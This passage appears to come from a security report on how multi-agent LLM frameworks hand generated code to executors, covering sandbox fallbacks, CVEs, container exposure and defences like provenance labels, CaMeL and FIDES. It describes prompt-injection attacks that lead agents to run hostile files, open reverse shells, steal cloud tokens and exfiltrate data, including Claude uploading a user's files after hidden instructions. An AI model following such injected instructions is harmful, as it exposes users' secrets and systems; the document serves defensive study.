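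The missing ctypes entry in CrewAI and the shell metacharacter flaw in MetaGPT were unintended defects, which upgrading can remove. AutoGen's early use of the host was documented behaviour, and so is Magentic-One's fallback. Upgrading to the newest AutoGen therefore doesn't remove the fallback, which developers can avoid only by explicitly supplying a Docker executor.

CERT/CC gave CrewAI's fallback its own vulnerability number even though CrewAI had documented it, so documented behavior can also count as a vulnerability. AutoGen's fallback is riskier in one respect, because it runs code directly on the host without even a weak sandbox, but it does at least issue a warning. AutoGen's documentation also describes a command filter for the local executor that is missing from the code.

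| Framework and version | Where code runs by default | If Docker or the sandbox is missing | Defects in this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen before 0.2.8 | Host | Makes no difference | None discussed here |
| AutoGen 0.2.8, and AG2's user proxy | Docker container | Stops with an error | None discussed here |
| AutoGen's MagenticOne before 0.7.2 | Host | Makes no difference | Promised command filter absent from the later local executor |
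| AutoGen's MagenticOne from 0.7.2 | Docker container | Falls back to the host with a warning | The same missing filter; the warning can give the wrong cause |
| AutoGen's CodeExecutorAgent | No default; the developer supplies an executor | Depends on that executor | The same missing filter if the developer picks the local executor |
| AG2's executor factory | No default; error if the developer names none | Depends on the executor | None discussed here |
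| Agent Framework, March 2026 guide | Provider's machines, if the developer adds the hosted tool | No local fallback | None discussed here |
| Agent Framework's separate CodeAct package (alpha) | New micro-VM for each call | Running code fails | None discussed here |
| CrewAI before the tool's removal, with code execution on | Docker container | Falls back silently to SandboxPython | Escape through ctypes (CVE-2026-2275); unsafe fallback (CVE-2026-2287) |
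| CrewAI after the removal | No built-in tool; external sandbox if the developer adds one | Depends on the outside service | CrewAI reports the earlier flaws fixed |
| MetaGPT's QaEngineer through 0.6.4 | Host, when tests are on | Makes no difference | Shell metacharacters (CVE-2024-23750); fixed version disputed |

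## How much does a container protect?

A container changes what a running program can reach. That might be an almost empty disk, or it might include the user's documents, if the developer has shared the folder that holds them with the container. Putting the executor in a container would not have lowered the success rates in the reverse-shell tests, because a container doesn't make an orchestrator less likely to treat a false error as real.

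A container's protection therefore depends on what the developer puts into it and connects it to, and on how hard it is to break out of. None of the data thefts described below involved a breakout.

### What enforces the limit

| Where the code runs | What enforces the limit | What the code still shares or can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Host process | The operating system, through the user account's permissions | The user's files, environment variables, network and kernel |
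| Restricted Python interpreter | Python code in the same process | The process itself and, if the code gets past the checks, everything open to the user account |
| Container | The host's kernel | That kernel, plus any folders, credentials and network access the developer provides |
| Virtual machine | A hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several | The hypervisor and the hardware, plus whatever the developer provides |
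| Remote sandbox | The provider's containers or virtual machines | The files and credentials the system uploads, and the provider's network |

A restricted interpreter such as CrewAI's SandboxPython relies on a list of blocked modules, and one omission can defeat it, as the missing ctypes entry showed. Even a complete list would be weak. A permitted module may have imported a forbidden one, leaving it accessible through the permitted module. Python also lets a program inspect the objects it already has and follow their references to other functions, so it may not need to import anything. The checks also run in the same process as the hostile code, which may be able to alter them.

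NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (2026) makes the related argument that checks inside an application don't cover other programs it starts, because the application can't see or control what they do once they are running. Limits set by the operating system apply to every process in the sandbox.

Python can be confined safely if the limits are enforced beneath Python, as with WebAssembly, a program format that browsers run in a confined environment. Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities* compares two ChatGPT features, Canvas and Data Analyst. Canvas ran Python in WebAssembly, as a single process with its files in memory. Data Analyst used a container, which allowed several processes and a full file system, including folders mounted from outside the container.

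Programs in a container have their own view of files, processes and the network, but they share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program out. A virtual machine has its own kernel. NVIDIA recommends virtual machines for agents that run arbitrary code, and says the extra delay is often small compared with the time a language model takes to reply. It places gVisor, which handles a container's requests in a separate kernel, between containers and virtual machines.

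A virtual machine confines only what runs inside it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes Cowork, a desktop product for office work. Cowork at first ran the whole agent in a virtual machine. Anthropic later moved the agent's control loop outside, because the product was unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. It also moved out locally installed tool servers, some of which had to work with databases on the host. The code the agent writes still runs inside. Isolation also kept companies' own security software from inspecting the agent.

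### What AutoGen's container can reach

Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.code_executors.docker._docker_code_executor* shows that AutoGen's current Docker executor, unlike the local executor, does not copy AutoGen's environment variables. Keys for model services therefore stay outside the container unless the developer passes them in some other way.

The Docker executor mounts a work folder with write permission. By default this is a new temporary folder, but Microsoft's *autogen_ext.code_executors.docker* documents a development version of AutoGen 0.4 in which it was the current directory, which on a programmer's machine is often the project itself. A developer can also mount extra folders. The example in the source code mounts a user's entire home folder as writable, which would give code in the container access to most of what the container had kept from it.

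The executor passes no network setting to Docker, and the class doesn't offer one, so the container uses Docker's default network, which allows outgoing connections. A developer who wants the network off has to arrange it outside the class or write another executor. The executor also sets no memory limit and doesn't choose a less privileged user. AG2's *DockerPythonEnvironment* gives developers more control, with settings for folders, environment variables and the network. Its network setting defaults to "None", which in Python normally means "not set", so it probably leaves Docker's default network on.

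AutoGen's current executor, unlike the one in version 0.2.8, keeps one container running until the calling program stops the executor. Hostile code can leave a background process or an altered library in that container, which can then affect harmless code that runs later.

In its older documentation, Microsoft recommended that developers who run AutoGen itself in a container mount the Docker socket there. Programs use this socket to send commands to Docker, so AutoGen can then start a separate container for the generated code. Code in that separate container can't access the socket. But if a developer uses the local executor instead, the code runs in AutoGen's own container and can use the socket to start another container with the host's folders mounted, which in practice gives it control of the host.

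### Unit 42's tests of code interpreters

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in 2025 what hostile code could take from a container without escaping it. The team built the same investment assistant twice, once with CrewAI and once with AutoGen. An orchestrator passed requests to a news agent, which could search and read the web, and a stock agent, which had a database and a code interpreter for drawing charts. The interpreter ran in a Docker container.

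In one test, the container had a mounted folder for exchanging files, and the folder held credentials that a developer might have left there by mistake. The attacker had the stock agent search the folder and return what it found. The attacker asked for the output in encoded form because many models refuse to print passwords and keys.

The other test used a cloud metadata service. A program on a rented cloud machine can ask this service for information about the machine, and the response may include a temporary token for the account the machine uses to access other cloud services. The code in the container requested the token over the network and received it. An attacker with that token could act as the machine and, if the account's permissions allowed it, read the owner's cloud storage. Removing every password from the container's disk would not have prevented this, because the token came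 from outside the container.

The attacker in these two tests was a user who typed the requests, so the tests don't show that a web page could have caused the same theft. Unit 42 gave no success rates, and it chose what to leave in the folder. The tests are good evidence of what a container with these settings exposes, but they don't measure how often developers use such settings. Unit 42 blamed the configuration and the tools rather than either framework. That seems fair for the stray credentials, but less fair for network access if a framework's own executor leaves it on.

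### A project folder and an open network

Suppose a developer asks a group of agents for a chart of last year's sales. The executor runs in a container on a cloud machine. To supply the sales file, the developer mounts the whole project folder with write access and leaves the network open. The folder also contains the source code of the company's website and a file with the password for a payment service. One of the agents reads a hostile web page, and the executor runs the attacker's program.

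The program can't open the developer's other folders, but it can read the password and send it anywhere, open a reverse shell into the container, and request a token from the metadata service. It can also add a few lines to the website's code. These will run outside the container the next time the developer starts the website, so the attacker escapes without exploiting a flaw in Docker. NVIDIA describes a similar route through configuration files that coding tools run automatically, and advises blocking agents from changing such files even inside the work folder.

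The developer can now add restrictions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place.

| Added restriction | What the program can no longer do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Make the project folder read-only and add an empty folder for the chart | Alter the website's code | Steal the password, the code and the sales data |
| Mount only the sales file and the empty folder | Read the password and the website's code | Steal the sales data; request the cloud token |
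| Block the metadata service and internal addresses | Obtain the token or probe the company's network | Open a reverse shell; send the sales data out |
| Allow connections only to a short list of outside services | Connect directly to the attacker's server | Send the data through a service on the list |
| Turn the network off | Send or download anything by itself | Falsify the chart; put sales data in its output |
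| Delete the container after each run | Leave anything in it for the next program | Do harm during its own run |
| Use a virtual machine | Attack the host's kernel directly | Misuse the sales file and its own output |

Turning off the network first would have stopped the program from sending out the password, but not from changing the website. Mounting only the sales file first would have protected the password and the website, but left the token and the company's internal network exposed. Anthropic argues for limiting access to both files and the network, partly because each limit protects the other. For example, a program that can change system files may be able to restore its own network access.

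A list of permitted services is harder to get right than it appears from the table. NVIDIA also recommends restricting DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up. A permitted service may also accept uploads from strangers. Anthropic describes such a case in Cowork, which needed access to Anthropic's own servers. A file in the user's work folder contained hidden instructions and an access key belonging to the attacker. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the list. Anthropic now checks that each request carries the session's own token.

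The University of Cambridge's guide to Docker sandboxes recommends a network profile that permits common development services and blocks everything else, with additions for each project. In the guide's setup, the login token for Claude also stays on the host. Restricting the network this way is much safer than leaving it open, but eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* reports attacks on another sandbox in which secrets could leave through GitHub and npm, which many developers would allow.

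### Secrets that arrive with the code

Removing secrets from the container doesn't help if another agent puts them into the code that runs there. Trail of Bits demonstrates this in pajaMAS, starting from the planted rule to pass on any code found on web pages. The web-surfing agent opens a page of medical records, which enter its context (the text its model can read). A later page contains unfinished code. The agent completes the code using the medical data and passes it to the code execution agent, which runs it and sends the records out.

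In this attack, the executor needs no access to the records because the source code it receives already contains them. Stricter rules on folders and credentials would therefore make no difference, though blocking the executor's network access would stop this particular program. Trail of Bits uses the case as an example of what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The web-surfing agent supplies the data and the hostile content, and the executor supplies the connection, so someone reviewing either agent alone could miss the combination.

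Triedman and colleagues measured a related attack on CrewAI, the only framework in their study that supported additional sources of data about the user. A hostile file or web page told the system to write a profile of the user, with details such as a name, an email address and a social security number. The system then had to download a script and use it to send the profile to the attacker. They tested every combination of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for the orchestrator and the other agents.

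| Orchestrator | Other agents | Reverse shell, local file | Data theft, local file | Reverse shell, web | Data theft, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 68% | 37% | 62% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | 70% | 65% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | 30% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 48% | 42% | 43% | 3% |

Triedman and colleagues describe data theft as slightly less effective than the reverse shell, probably because it takes more steps. That fits the results for local files, where the average falls from 54% to 42%, but the drop for web content is large, from 38% to about 17%.

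They also found that theft succeeded more often with GPT-4o as the orchestrator, likely because a better model completes long attacks more reliably. On average, theft through local files succeeded about 51% of the time with GPT-4o and 33% with the other orchestrator. For theft through the web, the rates were 23% and 11%. A developer who upgrades the orchestrator might therefore make this attack more likely to work. Changing the model behind the other agents had no consistent effect. With GPT-4o mini in those roles, theft through local files succeeded more often under both orchestrators, while theft through the web succeeded less often.

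These rates show that the agents would collect private data and try to send it, which is a danger even when the executor starts with an empty disk. The rates don't measure how much a container helps, because Triedman and colleagues did not compare network or folder settings. With the network off, the agents might still have written the profile, but a script in the container could not have sent it.

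### What the executor sends back

Even without network access, a container has to return something to be useful. AutoGen's Docker executor returns the program's printed output and exit code, and anything in the work folder is available outside the container while the executor is running. A hostile program can print a new false error, which then reaches the other agents as a result from their own executor. Anthropic also warns against trusting another agent's output more than raw tool results.

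Files from the container also warrant suspicion. Park warns in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* that an attacker could use code execution to insert malicious content into files. If a user uploads a spreadsheet for analysis and then opens the returned copy on a laptop, the container no longer limits what that file can do.

The output can also carry private data to an agent that has a network connection. In another of Unit 42's tests, a hostile web page made the assistant put a summary of the user's conversation into a web address and open it with the news agent's web reader, which sent the summary to the attacker's server. That attack ran no code, but a hostile program in a container without a network could print the sales data with a similar instruction. It would depend on another agent to follow the instruction.

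### When isolation may be enough

A container protects well enough for some tasks. Suppose a user wants a chart of published rainfall figures. The executor can run in a fresh container with no network access and a copy of one public file, and the system can discard the container afterwards. A hostile program could waste processor time or draw a false chart, but it would find no secrets to steal and have no direct way to send them out. If the system also limits time and memory, many developers would reasonably accept that risk without inspecting every script.

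Anthropic's experience gives this view some support. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container with temporary files and no access to the user's computer. Anthropic calls the potential damage minimal but says this setup limits what Claude can do. It also reports that gVisor and its hypervisors have been dependable, and that the part that failed was the network filter it built itself. Anthropic is describing its own products, but its account is more credible because it includes several of its own security failures.

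Turning off the network also prevents AutoGen assistants from installing missing libraries, as they often do. Developers can avoid this problem by putting the usual libraries in the container's image, the template from which Docker creates the container. Microsoft describes a custom image as a simple way to supply whatever the code needs.

The rainfall example is safe partly because the other agents have no access to secrets either. If the same agents could read the user's email and browse the web, a false error in the executor's output could still lead them to send private data to an attacker without using the container again.

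## How can the hand-off itself be guarded?

A container limits a program that is already running. A guard on the hand-off acts earlier, when an agent asks the executor to run something. One case is enough to compare the available guards. A user asks for a summary of a hostile web page that contains a false error, and the orchestrator ends up having a file from the page downloaded and telling the executor to run it. The instruction to the executor includes the file path but doesn't mention the page.

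| Guard | What it inspects | Does it stop the case? | Legitimate work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing closed | Whether the container is available | Only if the container is missing | All code, until someone restores the container |
| Human approval | Whatever the person reads | If the person asks why a summary needs a program | Unattended runs |
| Pattern blocklist | The text of the command | Almost never | Harmless commands that match a pattern |
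| Reviewing model | The request, or the file if the model opens it | Sometimes | Harmless code that looks odd |
| Fixed workflow | Nothing; software sets the order of steps | Yes, if no step runs code | Repairs and changes of plan |
| Privilege separation | The form of what passes between agents | Yes, if no free text from the page gets through | Code that depends on explanations or examples from outside |
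| No executor | Nothing | Yes | Any task without a ready-made tool |
| Provenance tracking | The sources behind the request | Yes, if the labels are right | Any code that outside content has shaped |

### Checking the request

Failing closed is the simplest guard, and the one that depends least on what the request contains. The executor refuses the downloaded file along with everything else if Docker has crashed, but runs the file in the container if Docker is working. Failing closed is more useful when a developer applies it to the other guards too, so that the executor also refuses when the reviewing model doesn't answer or the approval function raises an error.

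Human approval can stop the file from running, because a person who asked for a summary has good reason to be surprised by a request to run a file. Early AutoGen and AG2 allow for this through their human-input setting, and MagenticOne does through its approval function. But the person has to compare the request with the original task, because the command itself looks ordinary. In early AutoGen, an empty reply lets the code run, so pressing Enter out of habit approves the file.

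A person who answers many such prompts may start approving them out of habit. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. If an assistant asks before every shell command, they expect its users to face many commands that only an expert could judge. With coding agents, the attacker may not need the user to approve anything that looks suspicious. The agent can write a program that imports a malicious package, and the user may then install the package when the program fails.

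A blocklist such as AG2's sanitize_command has nothing to match in this case, because the command only starts a file and the harmful code is inside the file. A list of permitted commands is stricter but can still let harmful code run. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the common search command "find" can run code on the files it finds, and suggest giving the agent a tool that can only search. AG2 also has a blunter setting, which makes the executor save code in a given language without running it. Turning off shell scripts this way would stop a shell command from starting the file, but a few lines of Python could still start it, so the developer would have to turn off Python too.

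A reviewing model did well in some of the tests described earlier and badly in others. To guard the hand-off, it has to read the file itself as well as the instruction to run it. The system also has to ensure that nobody swaps the file after the review, for instance by recording a hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) and having the executor check the file against it before running anything.

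Models that check for attacks also tend to do worse once attackers know about them. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, describe an experiment by Nasr and colleagues on twelve published defences that rely on filtering or on the model's own resistance. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, and most failed more than 90% of the time against attacks designed for them. Repeated attempts also make attacks more likely to succeed. In coding environments, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. These results are a reason to use a reviewing model as one layer of defence, rather than as the only safeguard between a web page and an executor.

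### Taking away the choice

In a fixed workflow, ordinary software decides which step comes next. A summary workflow might fetch the page, summarise it and show the result. The false error may end up in the summary, but no agent can respond to it by calling the executor. The protection comes from leaving the executor out of any workflow that doesn't need it. A fixed order alone isn't enough, since AutoGen's round robin also has one and includes the executor. Trail of Bits advises developers to ask first whether they need a multi-agent system at all, because a workflow with a little agent behaviour solves many problems.

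Some tasks vary too much for a developer to write the steps in advance. In the plan-then-execute pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, a model lists the steps after reading the user's request and before reading anything untrusted. A hostile page then can't add a step, but it can still influence what happens within one. For example, an assistant whose plan is only to find and move files could still be induced to copy sensitive ones to a public network drive. If the plan includes writing and running a script after reading the page, the page can influence what the script does without changing the plan.

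The drawback is reduced flexibility. AutoGen's assistant responds to a missing library by installing it, a step nobody planned. A developer can write an exception for that, such as allowing packages from a short approved list, but only for problems they foresee.

Privilege separation keeps the agents that read outside content apart from those that can take dangerous actions. It also has to restrict what the reading agent can report. AutoGen and CrewAI divide work among agents, but this doesn't separate privileges, because the reading agent's report still reaches the orchestrator as free text.

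The dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, does so with two models. A quarantined model with no tools reads the page, and a separate privileged model has the tools. When the privileged model requests a summary, it receives only a placeholder, so neither the page nor the false error reaches it. Ordinary software fills in the text when showing the summary to the user. If the privileged model needs information from the page, the software can restrict the answer to a yes or no, a number or an item from a list. Trail of Bits gives the example of a weather assistant whose memory should accept only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius".

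A coding agent loses more useful information under this arrangement than a summariser does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' safest design for a coding agent converts online documentation into a strict description of a library's functions, with names limited to, for example, 30 characters. The conversion probably removes any attack, but it also removes the explanations and worked examples that programmers read documentation for.

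A milder form of separation applies rules to each tool call. Progent, one such system, gives an agent only the privileges its task requires. Here, a rule that the executor may run only files written by the coding agent would stop the downloaded file from running. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack they wrote by hand to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They call this one small data point, from a weak model and a single attack template.

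Removing the executor eliminates the hand-off completely. CrewAI did this when it withdrew its code tool. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* promotes Copilot Studio, the company's product for building agents, partly on the grounds that its agents use predefined actions, which limits their exposure to arbitrary code. Without an executor, a user can get a chart of share prices only if someone has already built a charting tool. A ready-made tool can still run code by accident, as the search tool in Semantic Kernel's hotel example did.

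### Labelling every value with its source

Provenance tracking records which sources influenced each request, but leaves the route to the executor open. Security researchers also call it taint tracking, and it is part of the field of information-flow control. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the subject, concludes that an action can be unsafe because of what influenced it as well as because of its content.

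Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the method formally and built a system called FIDES around it. Each value carries one of two integrity labels, T for trusted or U for untrusted. (They also label confidentiality, to control who may see a value.) The operation ⊔ combines labels:

T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U.

If a model reads inputs with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, its output gets the label ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ. This rule is deliberately cautious because the system can't reliably tell which inputs affected the output. A single untrusted sentence in the input therefore makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted.

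The system checks the labels just before a tool call. Let ℓ_f be the label on the decision to call the executor, and ℓ_c the label on the code or file it is to run. The executor may go ahead only if

ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ_c = T.

| New value | What influenced it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a summary | The user | T |
| Text of the page | The web | U |
| Web-reading agent's error report | The request and the page | U |
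| Orchestrator's order to download the file | The request and the report | U |
| Downloaded file | The web | U |
| Orchestrator's order to run the file | The request and the report | U |

The executor refuses the last order because both labels are U. If the developer applies the same rule to downloads, the system stops two steps earlier. A more persuasive false error would make no difference, because neither the labels nor the check depends on its wording.

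The basic method blocks too much. Once the orchestrator has read a web page, it can't take any action that requires trust for the rest of the conversation. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The planner, the part of the system that chooses the next action, sees only the variable's name and can pass it to a tool without reading the contents. If it needs to know what the variable holds, it can ask a quarantined model. It can also request an answer of a restricted type, such as true or false, and the developer's policy may treat such a small answer as harmless. That is reasonable only if every possible answer leads to a safe action. If the planner asks whether the page needs its helper program to run, an attacker who controls the page needs only the answer "true" to get that program run.

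### Why code needs a stricter rule than email

FIDES's policy for sending messages can require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient while allowing the text to come from the web. The worst result is a misleading message to the right person. The same policy would be unsafe for an executor, because its argument is a program. If a user asks the system to download a tool and run it, the decision is trusted, but the file's author still chooses what the program does, which is why both labels in the rule matter.

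A program can, however, read untrusted data, provided that the model that wrote the program hadn't read the data first. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to an agent that answers questions about a database. The model writes Python to analyse the query results without seeing them, so text planted in the database can't influence the code. The same approach would work for the share-price chart. The drawback is that the agent can't look at the results and decide whether they answer the question.

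The labels also have to stay attached as messages pass between agents. The frameworks pass messages largely as text, so a label needs its own field, which software fills in and no agent can edit. If the label were part of the text, an attacker could write a "trusted" label into a web page. Trail of Bits suggests a similar design, in which each input carries metadata about its source, the system adds to that metadata as the input moves between agents, and a check independent of any model blocks invalid transitions.

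Hand-offs through files need particular care. The order in the case contains a path, which may look trustworthy because the system itself chose the folder, but the label that counts is the one on the file's contents. MetaGPT's Engineer sends its tester an empty message, so there the labels would have to attach to files in the repository. Costa and colleagues' model covers this by giving whatever a tool writes to storage the combined label of the call and everything the tool read. A preference that an agent saved from a web page would still be untrusted weeks later, and so would a false error printed by a program that had read untrusted data.

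Someone still has to assign the original labels, and this is the weak point. Systems of this kind usually trust all user input, so the hostile web address in one of the pajaMAS demonstrations would count as trusted if a user pasted it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also notes that FIDES and similar systems assume the tools themselves are trustworthy, which leaves out the malicious search parser that Trail of Bits built. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats a value as trusted if its label was forgotten. A developer who wants the executor to fail closed needs unlabeled values to default to untrusted.

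Labels could make human approval more useful. The system could run code without asking when only trusted sources had influenced it, and otherwise show the person which untrusted page or file was involved. People would tire less with fewer prompts, and a prompt that identifies a stranger's web page as the source of the request is easier to judge than one that shows only a file path.

### CaMeL's program

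CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines provenance tracking with the dual-LLM pattern. Its privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that calls tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step. Each value carries a tag, called a capability, that records where it came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these tags before every tool call. To make sense of untrusted text, the program calls a quarantined model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use CaMeL as their example of a pattern they call code-then-execute.

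For the summary, the program would fetch the page, have the quarantined model summarise it and show the result. It would contain no call to an executor, and the interpreter has no way to add one later. The quarantined model might repeat the false error in the summary, so the user could still read that a file needs to be run. If the user instead asked for code based on a tutorial on the page, the quarantined model would write it, its tags would show that it came from the web, and a policy against running untrusted code would block it, even if the tutorial were honest.

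CaMeL's defense against generated code also relies on generated code, but its model writes the program before any untrusted text arrives, and the interpreter limits the program to tool calls that the policy allows.

### Security and lost work in the tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. A basic planner with no label checks allowed 152 successful attacks. FIDES with its checks turned off still allowed 21, because the planner can choose to open the variables that hide untrusted text. Hiding the text is therefore not enough. With the checks on, AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks, but the researchers read the records and concluded that none had succeeded.

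The zero may be hard to repeat in practice because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This was a clear test of whether the checks work with correct labels, but a developer of a real system doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear.

The next table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| AgentDojo environment | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner with checks | FIDES with checks |
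|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The unweighted averages of the columns are about 84%, 42% and 50%. FIDES therefore recovers some of the work that the checks block, but half the tasks still fail. Some of these failures are due to the model. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Other failures occur because the policy works as intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker wants the agent to do.

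According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers found that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

Later runs by other groups confirm CaMeL's security but show a much larger loss in tasks completed. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 31% of tasks under attack and 30% without an attack. *Kairos* (2026) reports that attacks on CaMeL succeeded 0.4% of the time on average and that it completed 37% of tasks under attack. In the same comparison, Progent let through 5.4% of attacks and completed 70% of tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs of the banking tasks, or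 37.5%, with its policy checks on.

Each of these works proposes a rival to CaMeL, so its researchers had less reason than CaMeL's developers to get the best results from CaMeL. *SecureClaw* also had to adapt CaMeL's released code to its own set-up, and the models differed. But poor tuning is unlikely to explain the banking figure. Costa and colleagues' basic planner also completed 37.5% of the banking tasks with checks on, and *Kairos* measured 36% for CaMeL on those tasks under attack. Strict checks seem to make roughly the same tasks impossible whoever implements them. Better designs recover part of the loss. The system proposed in *The LLMbda Calculus* completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its checks always on.

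AgentDojo may also understate how much defences reduce task completion in open-ended work. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on tasks that change more as the agent works. GPT-4o with no defence completed about half the tasks under attack on both benchmarks. Most of the defended versions still completed more than half on AgentDojo, but on *AgentDyn* all of them completed far fewer than the undefended model. Writing and debugging code is closer to the *AgentDyn* tasks, because each error message changes the plan.

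### Neither test had an executor like AutoGen's

The published figures for CaMeL and FIDES come from single agents that send messages, book travel and move money in AgentDojo's simulated applications, not from teams of agents with a component that runs arbitrary programs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a coding agent, a shell assistant and a database agent with a Python interpreter, but they argue from each agent's design and don't measure attack rates or how much useful work was lost.

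*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) comes closer by extending CaMeL to several agents and restricting what they send one another. It compares this system with agents that each run CaMeL separately and with agents that have no such protection. The security tests use MultiAgentDojo, a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, so they are more relevant to messages between agents than to executors. The system also needs an exact description of each tool's output format, because CaMeL's model has to write the program that handles the output before seeing any. The standard tool descriptions in both benchmarks lacked this, and the system did poorly until the researchers added it. They consider adding it a small job that a developer does once for each set of tools.

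The method should probably stop false errors in AutoGen or CrewAI, because the argument depends on labels and not on what the tool does. It is much harder to predict how much work would be lost. A coding team spends much of its time reading error messages, documentation and other people's code, all of which a strict policy would treat as untrusted.

### OWASP's categories and the limits of a signature

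Two of the ten categories in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, directly concern the hand-off. One is unexpected code execution (ASI05), which Microsoft summarises as turning code that an agent writes or calls into unintended execution, compromise or escape. The other is insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07), where attackers fake, intercept or alter messages between agents because the system doesn't properly check who sent a message or whether it has changed.

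For ASI05, PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI05* lists hardened sandboxes, bans on "eval" (a function that runs text as code), inspection of agents' output, lists of permitted packages, and human approval for runs with higher privileges. PointGuard sells products for several of these, but the list is conventional. A sandbox limits the damage the downloaded file can do, and human approval might stop it. The ban on eval and the package list have no effect, because the file is a separate program that may not use either. Human approval can also fail. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes polished explanations that misled people into approving harmful actions, which OWASP lists as a separate category, ASI09.

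PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* lists measures for ASI07, including mutual authentication, signed messages, protection against replayed messages, fixed protocol versions and registries of verified agents. These measures stop an outsider from posing as the orchestrator, which is a threat when agents communicate over a network or find one another through a public directory.

Signatures don't stop a confused deputy. The orchestrator's software signs a message by combining it with a secret key, and the executor's software uses a matching key to check that the message came from the orchestrator and that nobody changed it on the way. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the purpose of signatures between agents as authenticity and integrity. The order to run the file passes both checks, because the orchestrator did send it and nobody altered it. The attacker influenced the orchestrator before it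 signed the order, when it read the error report. That report could have carried a valid signature too, since the web-reading agent did write it.

The account check in Google's code repository had the same gap. Signatures are more useful when they cover a provenance label as well as the message, because an attacker on the network then can't change the label from U to T. The system still has to determine the label by other means.

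The security company Aikido places the confused deputy under ASI03 in OWASP's list, the entry on identity and privileges, where readers may not think to look. The remedies include authorising every action. A team that carried out every measure PointGuard lists for ASI07 could still run the hostile file.

### Framework defaults or developers' settings?

When CrewAI first defended its fallback, it put some of the responsibility on the people who configure the system, as did Unit 42 in its tests of code interpreters. This position has some merit, because a framework's developers don't know whether a company's internal wiki is trustworthy, whether an application needs to run code at all, or how much lost work its users will accept. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, and recommend building agents for specific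 applications. On that view, whoever builds the application has to provide much of the security.

Trail of Bits puts more of the burden on frameworks. It considers most of them insecure by default and wants them to support checks that don't depend on a model. Defaults matter because many developers never make a decision about them, as Microsoft recognised when it made Docker the default in AutoGen. Another reason to put the burden on frameworks is that once a framework merges the user's request, a web page and an agent's report into one piece of text, a developer can't recover where each part came from.

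A developer can add only some guards without rebuilding the agent. Narisetty and colleagues note that Progent can run as a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools, without changes to the agent. A developer can therefore put rules in front of an executor today. CaMeL and FIDES replace the part of the system that plans, so every team that wanted one would have to rebuild its agents. A framework's developers could instead build it once for all their users.

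The frameworks should probably act first, by supplying what developers can't easily add themselves: a message format with room for labels, and an executor that refuses to run code when a label or a container is missing. Developers would then decide which sources to trust and which tasks justify an exception. Full provenance checks are harder to justify as a default while they block half of ordinary tasks, because many users would turn them off. AutoGen is in maintenance mode, so anyone who still runs it will probably have to add the guards themselves.
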